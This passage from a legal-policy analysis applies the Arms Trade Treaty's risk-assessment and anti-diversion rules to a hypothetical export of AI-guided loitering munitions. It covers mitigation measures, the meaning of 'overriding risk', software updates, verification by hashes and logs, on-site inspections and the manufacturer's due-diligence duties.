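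In another case, State B's police might fly the munitions over demonstrations and use the recognition software to pick out women activists. The police would not have to fire for this to count as facilitating violations, since the guidance gives intimidation by the mere presence of a weapon as an example. Attacks on people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity also fall under GBV. If the police singled out an ethnic minority regardless of sex, State A would assess that under the human rights heading instead.

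The guidance could miss new kinds of violence that an export makes possible, because step 4 covers only the acts identified in steps 1 and 2, which start from violence that is already prevalent. For example, a new recognition tool could let State B's police carry out a kind of persecution they never had the means for. Under the comments on step 1, officials should stay alert to changes in GBV, and State A should read that as including changes its own export would cause.

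### Matching mitigation to the cause

The usual mitigating measure is an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the arms and often for what purpose. Vestner found that a few states also have the buyer promise not to commit certain violations, but that measures aimed directly at Article 7 risks, such as training in IHL, are rare because they cost money. The Voluntary Guide quotes the ICRC's advice that measures must be timely, robust and reliable, and that promises do not replace the assessment.

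A promise will not stop a commander who intends to kill civilians, though training can help a careless one. Neither will improve the recognition software. To reduce the risk from its errors, State A would need tests on images from State B's own terrain, or an operator who approves each attack. If an operator rejected nine in ten incorrect flags and no correct ones, the civilian share would fall from 29% to about 4% on the supply road and from 68% to about 17% on the market road. This large gain would shrink if operators came to trust the labels, and Blanchard and colleagues list over-reliance among the factors that make autonomous weapons more dangerous.

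Beijer raises the problem that State A decides on one day, while training may take years to show results. State A can partly avoid this by making delivery conditional on the training and the local tests. It would then not have to rely on improvements that might never happen.

### What makes a risk "overriding"

States disagree about how large the remaining risk must be to count as "overriding" and require a refusal under Article 7(3). New Zealand reads the word as "substantial". Switzerland asks whether the harmful consequence is more likely than not. Under what Vestner calls the literal reading, the exporter weighs the harm against the export's contribution to peace and security and refuses if the harm is greater.

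The European Union's own legally binding rules require member states to refuse an export where there is a "clear risk" of serious IHL violations. EU governments have told the working group that they understand "overriding risk" in broadly the same way. But an EU official who addressed the group in March 2026 presented the two as separate thresholds. In either case, EU members have to satisfy both.

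If State A puts the chance of a serious violation at 30% after mitigation, it could license the sale under the Swiss reading. It would probably have to refuse if it applied "substantial" or "clear", although neither word has an agreed percentage. Under the balancing reading, its decision would depend on how much good it expected the munitions to do.

The treaty's wording gives the balancing reading some support, since "overriding" suggests a comparison and Article 7(1)(a) mentions contributions to peace and security. But peace and security is the only benefit the article names, so jobs at the manufacturer should not count, even though many national laws let officials consider the defence industry. Balancing also has a serious drawback, because a government that values an alliance highly enough could justify almost any risk to civilians short of an Article 6 case.

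The Swiss reading is more precise, but State A still has to decide whether the probability applies to each munition or to the whole order. If each of the 200 munitions had an independent 0.5% chance of being used in a serious violation, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%. State A would then refuse the export if it assessed the whole order, but approve it if it assessed each munition separately. Article 7 refers to "the export", which favours assessing the whole order. The Swiss reading could then be stricter than it sounds for any large sale to an army at war.

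### Must an exporter refuse what it cannot predict?

Unpredictability arguably rules out the export before any of these thresholds applies. Article 7(1) requires State A to assess the potential for harm. If nobody can estimate how the software will perform over State B's towns, State A has not made a real assessment, and it may not authorize an export without one.

The text of Article 7(3) weighs against requiring refusal when the risk is unknown. An exporter must refuse when it *determines* that there is an overriding risk, and not knowing is different from finding a risk. The article does not require proof that a weapon is safe. Such a requirement would also block most of the arms trade, since nobody who exports rifles can predict who will fire them in ten years. The comparison is imperfect, because an exporter can study an army's past conduct with rifles, while a new recognition model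 may have no record.

Better targeting may also spare civilians. If State B would otherwise shell the market road with unguided artillery, munitions guided by even mediocre software might kill fewer people. Colijn and Podar acknowledge that supporters of autonomous weapons expect such gains, but reply that the gains depend on reliable classification, which is in doubt. State A would also need to know that State B would use the munitions to replace the shelling, rather than for extra strikes it would never have attempted with artillery.

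Article 7 therefore obliges State A to look for the evidence, but not to refuse every weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict. An official who could have requested the test data but did not has hardly made an objective assessment, and a maker's refusal to provide them is a reason for suspicion. If the data do not exist, the uncertainty should count more heavily against the export the more civilians are exposed.

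On the invented figures, State A should refuse a sale that would let the munitions choose targets by themselves near towns. Attacking everything the software flags on the market road could not count as careful use, and even the supply road's 29% would be very hard to defend. A licence would be easier to justify if an operator had to approve each attack, State B agreed to keep the munitions away from places like the market road, and local tests confirmed the maker's figures before delivery. State A would still need good reason to think State B's commanders would respect those limits.

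## Diversion, software updates and checks after delivery

State A's officials based the licence on what they knew when they granted it. Over the next five years, the munitions may change hands, and the maker's contract requires it to update their software. Article 11 covers diversion, but for arms that stay with the buyer and are changed by updates, the treaty provides little beyond Article 7(7), on reassessing a licence.

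### Who has to prevent diversion

Article 11 obliges every State Party involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. As the exporter, State A must assess the risk beforehand and consider ways to lower it, such as vetting the companies involved, asking for assurances or running a joint programme with State B. The treaty text printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office lists refusal as one option among several and sets no threshold like the "overriding risk" at which Article 7 compels a refusal. Even so, diversion is among the most common reasons for denying a licence, according to Brian Wood (2020) in *Obligations to Prevent the Diversion of Conventional Arms*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute.

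The importer must give the exporter relevant information on request. Transit states must regulate shipments through their territory where this is "necessary and feasible". All these states must cooperate and exchange information, within similar limits. Any State Party that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, such as warning other states or opening an investigation. If State B has not joined the treaty, these duties do not bind it, and State A must obtain the same commitments through the licence or the contract.

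Many negotiating states wanted Article 11 to cover ammunition and parts too, at least for small arms, because cheap, portable and easily hidden items are more likely to be diverted. They failed to win consensus. Their reasoning applies even more strongly to a model file, which anyone with access can copy for free.

### Whether misuse is diversion

The treaty does not define diversion. The core case is arms reaching an unauthorized user, but it is less clear whether an authorized user can divert its own weapons by using them in an unauthorized way.

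The preamble supports the wider reading because it refers to diversion "for unauthorized end use and end users". Brian Wood uses it as a guide to Article 11, and notes that a 2008 General Assembly resolution on the future treaty had mentioned only diversion from the legal to the illicit market. The negotiators therefore went beyond the earlier wording. In Wood's view, Articles 6 and 7 largely determine which uses are unauthorized, and the crimes in Article 6(3) can never be authorized.

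The wording of Article 11, however, suggests that not every misuse is diversion. It encourages states to share information on matters such as trafficking routes, illicit brokers and methods of concealment, all of which concern arms reaching the wrong hands. If every misuse were diversion, the article would also repeat much of Article 7 with a vaguer test. Outside the treaty, the US Commerce Department has defined unlawful diversion as requiring both a wrong user and a wrong use.

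The wider reading seems better, because the preamble is part of the context in which a treaty has to be read. But this reading helps State A only if the licence makes clear which uses it authorizes.

### Four ways to lose control

If a colonel in State B sells 20 munitions to a militia, the sale is diversion on either reading because the militia is an unauthorized user. It is still diversion if State B's defence ministry approved the sale but State A did not.

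Suppose insurgents recover an unexploded munition and build copies. The original is in unauthorized hands. Wood infers that diversion includes losses from stockpiles, and capture in battle seems similar enough to count, although nobody in State B redirected the munition. State A never exported the copies, so they are not "transferred conventional arms" under Article 11. State A can still consider the risk of copying before it grants the licence. It could require the maker to encrypt the recognition model, so that insurgents who copy the airframe do not also get the software.

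In another case, an officer in State B sends the model files to a drone workshop abroad. The workshop, like the militia, is unauthorized, but a model file is not an arm covered by Article 2(1), so Article 11 does not apply on either reading. An inventory would not reveal the transfer, because State B would still have all 200 munitions. State A would have to rely on its national law and on an end-use promise that expressly covers software and model files as well as "the goods".

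Finally, the authorized army might retrain the recognition software to target people. The munitions have the same owner and have not moved, so there is no diversion on the narrow reading. On the wider reading, the answer depends on what State A authorized. If the licence only names State B's army as the end user, retraining may not breach anything, since IHL permits attacks on enemy fighters. If the licence limits the munitions to vehicles and mortars, using them against people is an unauthorized use.

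### The update in year two

In the second year, the maker offers an update that lets the munitions recognize people. The update could count as a new export, a part or a service under the treaty, or the treaty might not cover it.

It is difficult to treat the update as a new export of munitions, because State B already owns the munitions and none crosses a border. Experts who advised on the UN Register in 1992 described an arms transfer as physical movement together with a transfer of title and control. The update is probably not a part under Article 4 either, because the munitions are already assembled. It most resembles a service, but the treaty does not mention technical services. The treaty's minimum requirements therefore probably do not cover an update sent alone, even if State A's national control list requires a licence for it.

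The original licence gives State A a stronger basis for control. Article 7(5) requires authorizations to be "detailed" and issued before the export. State A cannot describe in detail an update that nobody has written, so if it licenses "five years of updates", it approves functions that no official has assessed. The treaty does not specify a remedy, but it is reasonable to infer that the licence should cover corrections to the functions State A assessed and require a new application for any other update.

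### Does Article 7(7) require a second look?

Article 7(7) applies when an exporter "becomes aware of new relevant information" after granting an authorization. The update should qualify, because State A's estimate of the harm depended on what the software looked for. The argument would be weaker if the maker had disclosed the planned feature in its application, since the information would then not be new. State A also has to learn about the update, and Article 7(7) does not oblige the maker to report it.

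Even when the information is new, the treaty only encourages State A to reassess, after consulting State B if appropriate. Other paragraphs of Article 7 use "shall", so the weaker wording looks deliberate. Article 7(7) also does not specify what should follow a bad result. If State B already has all 200 munitions, State A can withhold future support but cannot undo the delivery.

Control Arms went further in March 2026, telling the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that the provision is "not optional", that a state's obligations continue after it has approved a transfer, and that open-ended authorizations are inconsistent with Article 7(7). It used the wars in Sudan as its example. No delegation responded. In August, Control Arms observed that none of the group's recommendations specifically addressed the issue.

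The silence is hard to interpret. Several delegations had discussed reassessing, suspending and revoking licences earlier in the same meeting, so some governments evidently consider these steps available. Calling reassessment "not optional" goes further than the treaty's word "encouraged" allows. The objection to open-ended licences is stronger but also not conclusive, because a government can reassess a licence with no expiry date whenever it likes. However, there is no date by which an official has to review it. A single licence for five years of updates has much the same defect.

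### Measures State A could attach to the licence

Buyers of German weapons normally give an end-use assurance that they will not re-export them without German consent, according to the federal government's report on arms exports in 2025 (Bundesregierung, 2026). For small arms and light weapons, buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners must also promise not to transfer them to another user in their own country without consent. An assurance alone does not detect misconduct, but it makes later misconduct a breach. It fails if State B lies or if the wording covers only hardware. It restricts what State B may do with its own property but does not require State B to disclose military secrets.

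Article 7(5) requires export authorisations to be "detailed", which could be read as supporting a licence tied to a software version. The licence would record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software file. Any alteration to the file changes the code, so comparing codes could reveal an unapproved update or local retraining without exposing the model. State B would give up little secrecy, but it would need permission to change its own weapons. The main weakness is that a mismatch shows only that the file has changed, not whether the change is a harmless security fix or a new ability to target people.

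State A could therefore also require approval of major updates, though this is again an inference. This would catch the year-two update before it left the maker, but not a model that State B retrained itself. "Major" would be hard to define, because the maker could add thousands of pictures of people carrying tubes to the "mortar" category, leave the list of categories unchanged and call the result a bug fix. State A should therefore ask for results on a fixed set of test images before and after each update. The approval requirement would also make State B wait for a foreign government's consent to improve a weapon in the middle of a war. Some of those improvements would spare civilians, so corrections would need a much faster procedure.

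Logs could reveal more about how State B uses the munitions. Articles 7(2) and 11(2) mention programmes that the exporter and importer agree jointly, and this idea could be extended to a duty to retain logs. Each log would hold the software version, the label, the video and the operator's decision. The logs could expose attacks on people, attacks that nobody approved, and repeated mistakes. But a loitering munition destroys its own memory when it hits, so the ground station has to receive the data in flight. Jamming could keep it from receiving data from the same flights on which the munition acted without an operator. State B might also delete entries.

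Access to logs would intrude most on State B's secrecy, because logs record where its army is fighting and what it can see. State B might accept this if the logs stayed sealed until there was a credible report of civilian deaths.

Limits on where a weapon can attack, or on what types of target, are meant to prevent misuse rather than detect it. The software might block attacks inside a town, or State A might require the maker to lock the list of targets. The case for these limits is also an inference from the treaty's general provisions on mitigation. False satellite signals could defeat the geographic limit, and engineers with enough access could remove either limit. Insurgents who learned where the weapon could not attack would probably move there. State B may also object to a foreign government deciding where its army can fight on its own territory, or suspect that the weapon contains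 a hidden off switch. It could then buy from a supplier in a country outside the treaty.

If State B breaks its promises, State A can suspend support. Governments already discuss suspending licences when a buyer fails to comply, but extending this to software updates is an inference. Suspension does not help State A detect violations, and State B can still use the munitions it has already received. It could also make matters worse, because uncorrected software may make more mistakes as the battlefield changes. State A would do better to block new munitions and new functions while still providing safety fixes. State B would still depend on State A's goodwill during a war, so it has good reason to want the terms of suspension in writing.

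### What inspectors can and cannot confirm

Germany introduced on-site verification of exported weapons in 2015 and has carried out checks since 2017. The scheme covers only small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms exported to state recipients outside the EU, NATO and close partners. The buyer must consent to checks before Germany grants the licence, and officials later check whether the recipient still has the weapons. In 2025 they visited Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil. A buyer that refuses a promised visit or breaks its assurances will normally receive no more war weapons from Germany until it corrects the problem.

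That is a serious penalty, but the scheme covers a small part of the trade. Germany approved about €13.3 billion of military exports in 2025, much of it equipment that these visits do not cover. If State A copied the scheme and classed its loitering munitions as combat aircraft, the munitions would apparently fall outside the scheme.

Switzerland has been able to reserve a right of inspection since November 2012. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, SECO, checked weapons in Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India in 2024. When inspectors visited Jordan in February 2025, Jordan did not let them see certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The visit still provided useful evidence that Jordan had not kept its commitment to allow inspections.

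Swiss inspections may become rarer. They depend on the buyer declaring that it will not re-export the weapons, and a law that 54.3% of voters approved on 29 November 2026 no longer requires this declaration in every case. The government will still demand one where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Supporters wanted to strengthen the Swiss defence industry. Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reports that critics feared the change would give extremists and lawless states easier access to Swiss weapons.

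Practice elsewhere is uneven. The EU's revised rules of 2025 expressly recognize tools for monitoring end use, and the Council of the EU's guide to applying them, *Leitfaden zur Anwendung des Gemeinsamen Standpunkts* (2025), has a section on checks after delivery. Chile told the ATT working group that its own checks after delivery are limited and that it relies on diplomacy and assurances. Wilton Park's *Effective implementation of the ATT* (2026) links frequent reports of diversion partly to gaps in such checks.

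Inspectors counting State B's munitions would face two problems that mostly don't arise with rifles. First, State B is supposed to use the munitions up, so if inspectors find 150 of the 200, they must rely on State B's records to establish that its army fired the other 50. Second, a munition that targets people can look identical to one that targets only trucks, so even a perfect count would not show what the software targets.

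Inspectors could read the software's hash from each munition, but this extension of the visits is inferred from the existing programmes. Suppose State B has retrained ten of the remaining 150. A random check of 15 would include at least one altered munition about 66% of the time, and a check of 30 about 90% of the time. Even then, altered software might report the approved hash unless a protected chip calculated the hash independently. State B could also reinstall the approved version before an announced visit. Its army might have its own security objection, because inspectors would be connecting foreign equipment to weapons it was about to use.

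### The maker's own duty

The maker would probably know about a new function or a serious fault before State A did, because it holds the test data and writes the updates. In March 2026 the UN human rights office told the working group that arms companies should continuously assess and reduce human rights risks across their whole value chain, and that an export licence does not replace this responsibility. The office based this on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty.

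Many delegations accepted that companies have a separate responsibility, but insisted that states remain primarily responsible for regulating transfers. A clear majority supported writing voluntary guidance, though some had concerns about its scope and about duplicating existing standards. The working group recommended further consultations. Companies have not been eager to take part, and the treaty's secretariat reported cancelled speakers and few replies. Control Arms wants the process to produce a guidance document.

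For the year-two update, due diligence should mean testing whether the software can distinguish an armed fighter from a farmer carrying a tool, using images from State B's terrain. If it cannot, the maker should withhold the update even if State A's law would allow it. This is an inference from the general principles. The maker has a commercial reason to resist, because State B is paying for the update, so State A should not rely on the company's goodwill. State A could make the licence conditional on the maker promptly reporting new functions, test results and known failures, with penalties for concealment, so that its officials have the information they need to reassess the licence under Article 7(7).
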